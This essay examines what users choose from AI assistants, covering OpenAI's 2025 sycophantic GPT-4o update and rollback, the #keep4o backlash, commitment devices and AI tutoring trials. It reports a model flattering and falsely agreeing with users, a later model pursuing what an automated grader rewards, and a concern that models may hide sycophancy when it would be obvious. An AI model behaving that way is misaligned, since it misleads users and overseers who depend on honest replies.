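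People who grow attached to an AI product may keep paying for it after they stop enjoying it much. Suppose an AI companion costs $10 a month. At first the user gets $14 worth of enjoyment from it each month, but after half a year only $7. By then, cancelling would upset them, and they would pay $5 to put it off for another month. Keeping the companion for another month is now worth $12 to them, so they renew, though they would cancel if they considered only their enjoyment.

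The user in this example isn't making a mistake by renewing, since cancelling would hurt. But $5 of the $12 is relief from a loss they wouldn't face if they had never started. The company couldn't distinguish them from a customer who gets $12 of enjoyment, even if both bid honestly, because both would bid $12. A renewed subscription is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is doing someone good, although it isn't evidence of harm either.

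None of these trials observed real renewals. The researchers paid people to keep using an assistant they hadn't chosen, and nobody could switch to a rival, so the results show how feelings changed but not who would have left. A better test would pay a random half of subscribers to go without their assistant for a month, then take bids from everyone. A drop in the bids of those who went without would suggest that attachment had been raising them. Allcott and colleagues saw such a drop after people spent four weeks off Facebook. If the bids held steady, the optimists could more reasonably treat a renewal as a sign of value.

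## What users did when ChatGPT became more flattering and then less

Unlike the participants in the month-long trials, ChatGPT's users had chosen their assistant. During 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality first more flattering and then less. Hundreds of millions of people could complain, leave, pay for a different version or carry on as before. Their behaviour is market evidence about flattery, but OpenAI changed other things at the same time, so the effects of flattery are hard to separate.

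### A version that won its tests

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI trained it heavily on what users liked. Sam Schechner and colleagues described the method in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind they picked. Early versions trained this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected with voters on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One person who worked on the model also described a "'wow' bump" in daily use.

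People apparently came back more often to an assistant whose manner had improved more than its abilities, which is good evidence of demand for a likeable style. But the training could have rewarded clearer layout, friendlier wording or false agreement, and we can't tell from the number of daily users which of these qualities people liked.

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times how OpenAI chose its April update to GPT-4o. Engineers built many candidates, selected the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested them with some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred a version called HH and were most likely to return daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check" and objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people in over-the-top language. OpenAI released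 HH on 25 April despite the objection.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During training, OpenAI scores each reply by combining several *reward signals*, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

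Suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on users' reactions, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 8. OpenAI starts by counting only the main signal, then makes three changes that each shift 15% of the total weight to users' reactions. After the first change, the honest reply still scores higher, by 5.85 to 4.6. After all three, the flattering reply scores higher, by 5.8 to 5.55. Users' tastes stay the same throughout, so a sudden rise in flattery doesn't mean users have begun to want more of it.

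The A/B test is still evidence that users liked HH in the short run. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage of its review, and users may have taken the praise as sincere.

### Complaints and the rollback

Complaints from vocal users led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

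The test and the complaints can both be accurate. An A/B test averages over all its users, so a mild preference among most can outweigh strong dislike among a few. People may also have valued the praise less once they saw ChatGPT giving it to everybody. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told it was "amazing" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the compliments until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. Users who saw only their own chats had less reason to wonder about this than users whose social media was full of ChatGPT's compliments to other people.

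The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called *exit*, or by complaining, which he called *voice*. In April, OpenAI rolled back the more flattering version of ChatGPT in response to complaints, before exit could show up in its figures. We therefore can't tell from the rollback how many customers OpenAI would have lost by keeping that version.

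The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic but remained the default for months. Neither newspaper describes a comparable protest against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". Customers who complain only about obvious flattery would similarly teach a company to avoid only that kind.

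### The protest over GPT-5

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. When the company released it on 7 August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o and other older models for most users, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying customers could choose it again.

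The protesters had reasons to be angry besides GPT-5's colder tone, though they may have disliked that too. A second post by Willison (2025) quotes Altman's admission that the system for choosing between models had broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, links the anger to that system, which made a choice people had been making themselves. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost their workflows and others who felt they had lost a friend.

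*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign on X. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work; 6% did both. One user was unimpressed by GPT-5's intelligence, writing, "A lot of smart people are assholes." Lai argues that taking away people's choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights.

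In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Nearly 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
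| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

None of the categories covers wanting the chatbot to agree with you. But few people would openly campaign for that, and some may not have recognised it. In the *Science* experiments, many participants described sycophantic replies as objective or fair.

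The campaigners were also a tiny and unusual group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or roughly 110,000 for every account in Wu's larger group.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts about several companies' AI models. They used an AI model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative, and compared equal periods before and after each release. The table gives the changes in percentage points for four releases.

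| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Topics that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Lost features, worse performance |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Outages, censorship |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Elon Musk's politics |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the data, but complaints about performance grew alongside those about the loss of GPT-4o. Reception improved most with Claude 4, when Anthropic made its coding tool widely available. The share of posts about Anthropic's models that were positive rose from about 20% to 35% in the two years to late 2025. Some Claude models were among the least sycophantic in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so a relatively candid assistant can evidently become popular with Reddit users. Those users are more technically minded than most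 people, and may care more about working code than encouragement.

### "Code Orange"

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

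This is some of the best evidence for the pessimists, because Turley could see usage data that outsiders can't. But ChatGPT didn't shrink after GPT-5 arrived. Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, put the number of users at more than 800 million in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (November 2025), compared with 700 million weekly users in August. GPT-5's colder tone may have slowed this growth, but it didn't drive most users away.

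Rivals were also improving. A few weeks after GPT-5's launch, Google released a popular image generator, and its Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Daily user counts don't show whether people left ChatGPT for better pictures or because its tone had become cold.

The pressure pushed OpenAI back towards the data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal reports that OpenAI had by then adjusted its training to limit the influence of users' feedback. Personality was only part of the plan, as Altman also asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday (2025).

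Roytburg (2026) describes a Journal report from the following April that OpenAI's user growth was slowing and that the company had missed revenue goals. OpenAI had already released several warmer models by then, so warmth evidently wasn't enough to keep growth on target.

### Choosing a personality

The first of those models was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025 and called "more enjoyable to talk to". Users could already choose personality presets such as "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", and OpenAI added "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" (Axios, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*, 2025).

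OpenAI's research had found that some people wanted neutral, direct answers and others wanted empathy. Most wanted both from a single assistant, such as more empathy about relationships and more directness about copywriting. This fits the experiments in which flattery did best when people wanted personal advice. So someone who keeps the default setting may still want candour some of the time.

Simo's post gives no figures for how many people use each preset. It explains that a preset changes the style of the replies but not the model's capabilities, so "Candid" could mean blunter wording without more willingness to disagree.

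Simo admits that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might think about making him always agree with her, but she sees why that would be a bad idea. Readers who commented on the post differ widely in what they want. One describes ChatGPT as something like a friend and hopes for less paternalism, while another goes to Gemini for "the most objective pushback".

### Who still chose GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people wanted it. Only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

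Paying subscribers couldn't always get GPT-4o either. According to Wu, Turley had confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted it. Others had probably found what they missed in the newer, warmer models.

Even so, 2% would be a small minority of the people who could use GPT-4o, which had been back for almost six months. Many of the others may have kept the default, but people who badly missed the old model could have switched back by changing one setting.

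Daily posts with the #keep4o hashtag nevertheless peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users were revolting partly over the newer model's colder personality. The number of posts seems to reflect how strongly a few people felt. Suppose that 2% of subscribers would pay an extra $50 a month to keep GPT-4o and the rest would pay nothing. The average is only $1 per subscriber, so a large company might reasonably drop the model, while a small one could build a business serving the people who miss it.

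### Warmth and false agreement

HH was more effusive and more agreeable than earlier versions, and GPT-5 was less so on both counts. People who missed GPT-4o might therefore have wanted its friendly manner, its agreement or both.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found far fewer complaints about lost features and less emotional discussion of the model after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it aims to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. If GPT-5.1 restored warmth without false agreement, many users had probably been missing the warmth. But the complaints might have faded anyway, because paying users already had GPT-4o back and others had spent three months getting used to the change.

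For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI model score every reply out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, too close to tell apart. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis (9.20 to 8.41) but was more inclined to give advice best left to a professional. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook these changes in behaviour for a loss of empathy.

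Their test can't rule out a real loss of warmth. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in how the models normally behave. They also tested a small version of GPT-5, and their clinical measure of empathy may miss the jokes, praise and turns of phrase that people grew fond of.

People can also become attached to quite different models. Days before GPT-5's release, about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3. Platformer reported that mourners lamented the loss of its voice.

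There is better evidence that users want warmth and continuity than that they want false agreement. Thousands of people openly asked for warmth and continuity, while HH's blatant agreement annoyed many of the users who noticed it. It is harder to tell whether users want subtler agreement, because that may be part of what makes an assistant feel warm.

### Adjusting the tone in 2026

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner in 2026, and not every change made it more charming. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a more conversational default for GPT-5.2 in January, then more "measured and grounded" replies less than three weeks later. In March, OpenAI removed some unnecessary caveats from GPT-5.3, and then some of its teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the dangling questions that might keep people chatting on impulse. OpenAI cut back on them even while trying to increase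 use, perhaps because they annoyed people.

Users still disagree about how much ChatGPT flatters them. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, although the reviewer's own five tests suggested otherwise.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, had a different problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Altman saying the company has more work to do to make them "nice to work with". Mowshowitz found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, even though it can solve extremely hard problems. It often misjudges what the user wants and pursues what an automated grader would reward. More praise wouldn't fix that, but an assistant that understood the task better would be more pleasant and more useful.

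## Whether people pay for help with self-control

Subscribers who switched back to GPT-4o were choosing what they wanted that day. The student with the essay could instead pay a week ahead to make the essay-writer unavailable on the night. Economists have looked for similar purchases in banking, office work, gyms and phone use. Many people accept restrictions on themselves when they are free, but few seem willing to pay much for them.

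### What the student would pay

A week ahead, with a β of 0.5, the tutor is worth 7 units to the student and the essay-writer 5. A sophisticated student knows that they will otherwise choose the essay-writer, so today they would pay up to 2 units, the difference, to bind themselves to the tutor. If they paid on the night instead, they would agree to up to 4 units, because a future payment counts half.

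The payment depends on the β the student *expects* to have on the night. They expect the tutor to be worth 2 + 12 × (expected β) that night and the essay-writer to be worth 10. The two are equal when the expected β is two thirds.

| Expected β | Tutor's expected value on the night | What the student expects to do | Most they would pay today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Use the essay-writer | 2 |
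| 0.6 | 9.2 | Use the essay-writer | 2 |
| 2/3 | 10 | Just keep to the plan | 0 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | Keep to the plan | 0 |

The student's true β is 0.5 in every row, so without a restriction they always use the essay-writer. But they would pay 2 units for the restriction only if they expect their β to be below two thirds, and otherwise they would pay nothing.

The problem is worse with more typical values. Suppose the student has a β of 0.75 but expects it to be 0.84, much like the participants in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. If the tutor's later benefit were between 8 and 10.7, they would plan to use it and then drop it, but they would foresee this only if the benefit were below 9.5. Between 9.5 and 10.7, where they lose most by giving in, they would pay nothing to prevent it. Below 9.5, they would pay at most about 1.1 units. So even if many people have self-control problems and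 partly know it, we should expect them to spend little on solving those problems.

### Locked savings and self-imposed penalties

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that locked their money away until a date or a balance they had chosen. Although it paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, 202 clients (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept than other women, but the researchers found no clear link among men.

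After a year, clients who received the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a comparison group, a gain equal to 81% of what they had held at the start. Half of the new accounts, however, still held only the 100-peso opening deposit. Clients offered the lock were more likely to increase their savings than a third group, who had only received a visit encouraging them to save, but the difference in average savings between these two groups was not statistically significant. Clients who used the lock seem to have liked it, since they left the money in 109 of the 110 date-based accounts that reached their date within the year.

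People can also choose a restriction that is too weak. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine trial in which 42% of people accepted a limit on withdrawals and 27% accepted a plan to save in regular instalments. Clients on the instalment plan chose their own penalty for defaulting. The economist Anett John found that 55% of them defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low.

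The student could easily make this mistake. Suppose they expect a β of 0.6 and agree to forfeit 1 unit if they use the essay-writer. They expect to value the tutor at 9.2 and the essay-writer at 9, so the penalty looks large enough. But on the night their β is 0.5, and the tutor is worth only 8 to them, compared with 9 for the essay-writer. They use the essay-writer anyway and lose the unit, which leaves them worse off than if they had made no commitment.

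Penalties worked better in an Indian data-entry office. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, let 102 workers set themselves a daily target. Workers who met it earned the usual 0.03 rupees per correct entry, while those who missed it earned half that rate. Someone who set a target of 4,000 but completed only 3,900 correct entries would earn 58.5 rupees instead of 117. A target could never increase anyone's pay for a given amount of work, yet workers chose one 36% of the time. The option raised output by 6% among those who used it, about as much as an 18% rise in the piece rate would.

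The workers who chose targets were often the ones who needed them. Output rose by about 8% as the weekly payday approached, and workers with an above-average rise were 49% more likely to choose a target. This link grew stronger over the first months, which suggests that people were learning whether the penalties helped them. Workers were no keener to set a target the evening before than on the morning of the workday, which fits less well with a self-control explanation, since temptation should be easier to resist from further away. Kaur and colleagues suggest this was because workers didn't yet know in the evening whether a slow network or a late bus would make the target hard to reach.

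### Limits on phone use

Phones are a closer comparison with AI assistants. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and randomly gave some of them a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks.

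The researchers then asked these participants to choose between keeping the tool for three more weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. On average, people would forgo $4.20 to keep it, or about $6 a month. About 58% would forgo some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10. The researchers carried out the choices of only about one participant in 500, so a careless answer was unlikely to cost anyone money.

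*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems cost participants an average of about $4.62 each over three weeks. That is close to what people would give up for the tool, although the estimate comes from a simplified economic model. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company selling help with self-control would probably find a small group of keen customers and a large group with little reason to buy.

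How the researchers introduced the tool probably mattered a lot. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and about 5% of the people surveyed already used another app to do this. The surveys then guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and 89% set a limit that would have reduced their use. According to the policy brief, simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. Much of the demand seems to have existed already, but people needed help to act on it.

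Limiting time is a crude solution for an AI assistant, because a student could spend the same 20 minutes being tutored or having an essay written for them. A useful restriction would allow the tutoring and block the essay writing. An ordinary app blocker can't tell the two apart but the assistant can, so the company behind it would probably have to supply the restriction.

### Paying for good intentions

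Someone can also buy a product for their long-term interests because they *don't* foresee a self-control problem. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 per visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. On average, they could have saved about $600 over their membership.

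A sophisticated member might accept this cost, because a flat fee makes each visit free and so makes it easier to go. But members expected to go 9.5 times a month and went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, a $75 monthly fee works out at $7.89 per visit, which is a good deal. Many people had apparently chosen a contract that suited how often they expected to go. They were also slow to cancel, letting an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their membership.

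Similarly, the student might subscribe to a tutor in September but use a free essay-writer all term. The subscription would show that they wanted to learn, and the tutoring company would make money, but the student wouldn't learn much. Sales of an AI tutor or wellbeing app are therefore weak evidence that it serves people's long-term interests unless buyers also use it.

### Why so few people buy restrictions

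Markets have produced few commitment devices without help from behavioural economists, which is puzzling if present bias is common. For example, Karlan, one of the researchers behind the Philippine savings account, helped found stickK, a website where people stake money on their own goals. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that usually only a minority of people in experiments choose to restrict themselves, and that they rarely pay much to do so.

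Laibson's explanation is that restrictions also remove useful flexibility. In one of his examples, a person with present bias (β = 0.7) has to do a one-hour task. The hour costs them between $0 and $40, depending on what else they could be doing, and each day of delay costs $5. If they commit to doing the task on the first day, it costs $20 on average. If they can wait for a convenient day, they procrastinate somewhat, but the average cost is about $16, including the cost of delay. Someone with no present bias would average $15. Procrastination therefore costs this person about $1, while committing to the first day would cost about $4 more than staying flexible.

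The student faces the same trade-off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they fall ill on essay night, and that being limited to the tutor would then mean handing in nothing. The restriction is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 units today instead of 2. If the chance of illness were about 29%, it would be worth nothing. Exceptions can help, such as the Philippine bank's policy of releasing locked savings for a medical emergency if the client produced a hospital bill. An assistant could also ask why the student wanted the restriction lifted, though a desperate student might lie about being ill.

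Charging a price reduces demand further. In Laibson's calculations, a $5 charge removes most of the cases in which a sophisticated person would commit to a $20 task. Someone who expects a β of 0.85 but has one of 0.7 sees even less reason to pay. But Laibson concludes that people may adopt restrictions that are free or nearly free, as most participants did with the phone limits.

Some people who accept a restriction may not want one. Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer, which makes little sense as a way to overcome laziness. Accepting a contract also had little to do with how present-biased people were, and telling people about the problem reduced demand, although greater awareness should have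 increased it. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left consumers worse off overall.

Some people may have misunderstood the contracts, answered carelessly or tried to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that this is less likely to explain the phone limits, because participants set and kept them over 12 weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Those who used the limits most also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut back. This is a good defence of the phone experiment, and a similar one applies to the data-entry workers, who made the choice repeatedly. It works less well for the savings accounts that sat idle after a single deposit. If an AI company launched a strict mode, the number of people who still had it on after three months, including a few deadlines when they were tempted to turn it off, would be much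 better evidence of demand than the number who turned it on in the first week.

### When a rival is one tap away

Even if many users want an assistant to hold them to their plans, competition may fail to supply one. Gottlieb (2008), in *Competition over Time-Inconsistent Consumers*, studies markets where people can buy from several companies at once, and finds a sharp difference between products whose drawbacks come first, such as exercise, and products whose rewards come first, such as junk food.

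A gym can help its members by charging in advance and making each visit free. A rival gym selling single visits for $10 doesn't undermine this, because members would still rather go for free. Gottlieb finds that, for products like this, competition serves sophisticated customers efficiently even if they can buy elsewhere.

A tempting product needs the opposite kind of contract, with a high price at the moment of temptation. On essay night the student prefers the essay-writer to the tutor by 2 units, so a charge of 3 units per essay would keep them with the tutor. A company could attach this charge to a cheap subscription. But if writing an essay costs any AI company only half a unit, a rival could sell essays at that price. The student would then get 9.5 units from the rival and only 8 from the tutor, and would switch. A sophisticated student would foresee this and see no point in paying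 for the restriction.

Gottlieb and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, model companies that offer naive consumers contracts covering many periods. In the model, the harm from present bias disappears as the contracts get longer, provided each consumer can deal with only one company. Companies that can't demand exclusivity offer no commitment at all.

People can easily switch between AI assistants, since many users have several on the same phone and free versions are easy to find. If one assistant refuses to write a student's essay, the student may turn to another. The phone experiment found similar switching. Of the 22 minutes a day that the limits removed, about 12 went to other apps, on which people had been less likely to set limits. Participants' estimates suggest that another 4 went to the same apps and websites on other devices. Some of the other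 apps may have been less tempting, so the time spent on them wasn't necessarily wasted.

A phone maker or an independent blocking app could restrict every chatbot at once, but it would have trouble telling tutoring from essay-writing. The assistant can make that distinction, but it can't stop the student from switching to another one. An effective restriction would need both abilities. For example, the student's phone might allow only assistants whose developers promised to enforce the student's own rules.

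An imperfect restriction could still help people whose temptation is mild. Switching assistants takes a little effort, since the student has to paste in the draft and explain the assignment again. With a β of 0.5, that inconvenience would have to exceed 2 units to keep them with the tutor. With a β of 0.75 and a later benefit of 10 units instead of 12, the essay-writer leads by only 10 to 9.5, so half a unit of inconvenience would cancel its advantage. Gottlieb's result is therefore most discouraging for people with severe self-control problems, who also have the most to gain from a restriction.

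### Wanting everyone to stop

People may also want an option removed because other people use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given. The overall effect was negative after including the harm to people who stay off a platform while others use it. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

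Suppose a social media app takes up time worth $5 a month more to a student than the fun they get from it. If they were the only one of their friends to leave, they would also miss plans and jokes worth $30 a month to them. The student would demand $25 a month to leave alone, but would pay $5 a month for the app to disappear for everyone. Neither amount reflects a self-control problem, because staying on the app is always the student's best available choice.

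Assistants have weaker network effects than social media, because a student who stays off ChatGPT doesn't miss social events. Competition for grades or jobs could still create a similar trap. If a teacher grades on a curve and half the class hands in essays written by AI, a student who does their own work may fall behind. That student might refuse a restriction on themselves but vote for one on the whole class. Low demand for personal restrictions would then understate how many people would like an alternative to AI that writes their essays. Someone who uses an assistant to plan meals or fix code, however, has little reason to care whether others do too. The social media result doesn't show how common this trap is among users of assistants.

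### Blockers, reminders and therapy chatbots

Screen-time blockers are among the few commitment devices that people buy without prompting from researchers. In his lecture slides, Laibson (2018) lists web-blocking software first among a few common ones. Sellers compete with the free limits built into Android phones and iPhones, which are easier to override. The phone experiment suggests that more people would use stricter tools, since far more used its limits after some guidance than had been using a blocker before. The paper suggests that phone makers and platforms could regularly prompt people to consider limits, or set default limits that users can change. With either measure, people would not have to look for a product.

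Chatbots have so far adopted gentler measures. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. A reminder isn't a commitment device, because the user can dismiss it. It wouldn't help the student, who has thought about the choice and still prefers the essay-writer that night. It could help someone who is continuing on impulse, by giving them a chance to think about whether to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, weakening the impulse in this way can leave users better off even as their sessions get shorter. Whether real reminders do this depends on how many people stop to consider them.

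Someone else could also pay. An employer or insurer choosing a therapy chatbot doesn't face the user's temptation to switch to a more flattering one in the moment. Kaur and colleagues point out that employers also lose money when workers' self-control fails, so they have their own reasons to help. But those reasons cover only part of what is good for the worker. An employer may care much more about sick days than about whether someone's friendships improve.

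Paying for access also doesn't ensure that people use it. Many of the gym members DellaVigna and Malmendier studied had employer subsidies. Members on monthly contracts paid an average of $47 a month overall and $79 among those without a subsidy, but both groups averaged about four visits a month. Cheaper membership may have attracted people who were less keen on exercise, so the comparison doesn't prove that subsidies failed to encourage anyone to exercise. But an employer that counted memberships would have greatly overestimated how much exercise it was buying. An employer could make the same mistake by counting how many employees have access to a wellbeing chatbot when few of them use it.

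Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down in 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost of meeting US regulatory requirements, so the closure is poor evidence that employers or patients had stopped wanting it. But it shows that a product designed around users' health can face costs that a general-purpose chatbot avoids, even when people use both for comfort.

People who would never buy a restriction may still end up with one that suits them. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that even naive people can choose an organisation because its members have done well in the past, and accept its rules when they join. A student who sees no need for a block on AI essay-writing might still choose a tutoring service that has one because its previous students passed their exams. This would work only if the service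 published its results and the students who chose it didn't use another chatbot to write their essays.

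## What learners choose and what schools and parents buy

A tutoring service can publish its students' exam results, and researchers can go further by giving students an AI tool and then testing them without it. These experiments show that assistants designed for teaching often work when students use them. Getting students to use them is harder, which matters to the schools and parents who pay for them.

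### The Turkish maths trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. *PNAS* published the paper in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

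The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their notes and textbook, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's instructions included teachers' solutions, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the full answer.

| Estimated average score | Textbook | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
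| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. Its safeguards prevented the drop in exam scores, but students who used it learned no more than those with a textbook.

Students seem to have copied the plain chatbot's answers without studying them. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, and its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. If students had been learning from its solutions, using a wrong method in practice should also have misled them on the matching exam question, but they did not do noticeably worse on it.

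The tutor's large lead in practice scores came mostly from having the right answers. The researchers' estimates imply that on problems GPT-4 never got wrong, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 36 points and the tutor by 34. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so a student comparing the two today would probably see no advantage in the tutor until the exam.

Students might not notice a problem with their learning even after an exam. In a survey straight after each exam, students who had used the plain chatbot rated their learning and performance no lower than the textbook classes rated theirs. Students who had used the tutor thought they had done better, but they hadn't. Students can't see what they would have scored with a textbook, but a school can discover the problem by comparing classes.

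Bastani and colleagues also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with students in the textbook classes, those who had used the tutor offered 3.7 more minutes, and those who had used the plain chatbot offered a little over 2 more. This is weak evidence that students valued the tutor more, because the gap between the two groups is about as large as the margin of error on each figure and no student had tried both. The question was also about help during an exam, when even a student with no interest in learning would want a reliable assistant.

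### Trials with better results

A plain chatbot can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and their lead was still 0.21 a week later. However, the quality of the essays students wrote without help changed little.

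The tasks may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. The high-school students could copy solutions to the same kind of problem they later had to solve alone in the exam. The undergraduates needed to understand a new subject, and AI is good at explaining things. They also had little opportunity to get into the habit of handing their work to the AI. The trials also differed in the students' ages and the AI models, so this explanation is a guess.

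Assistants designed for teaching have mostly done well in recent trials. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that students mostly took in person with pen and paper. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam.

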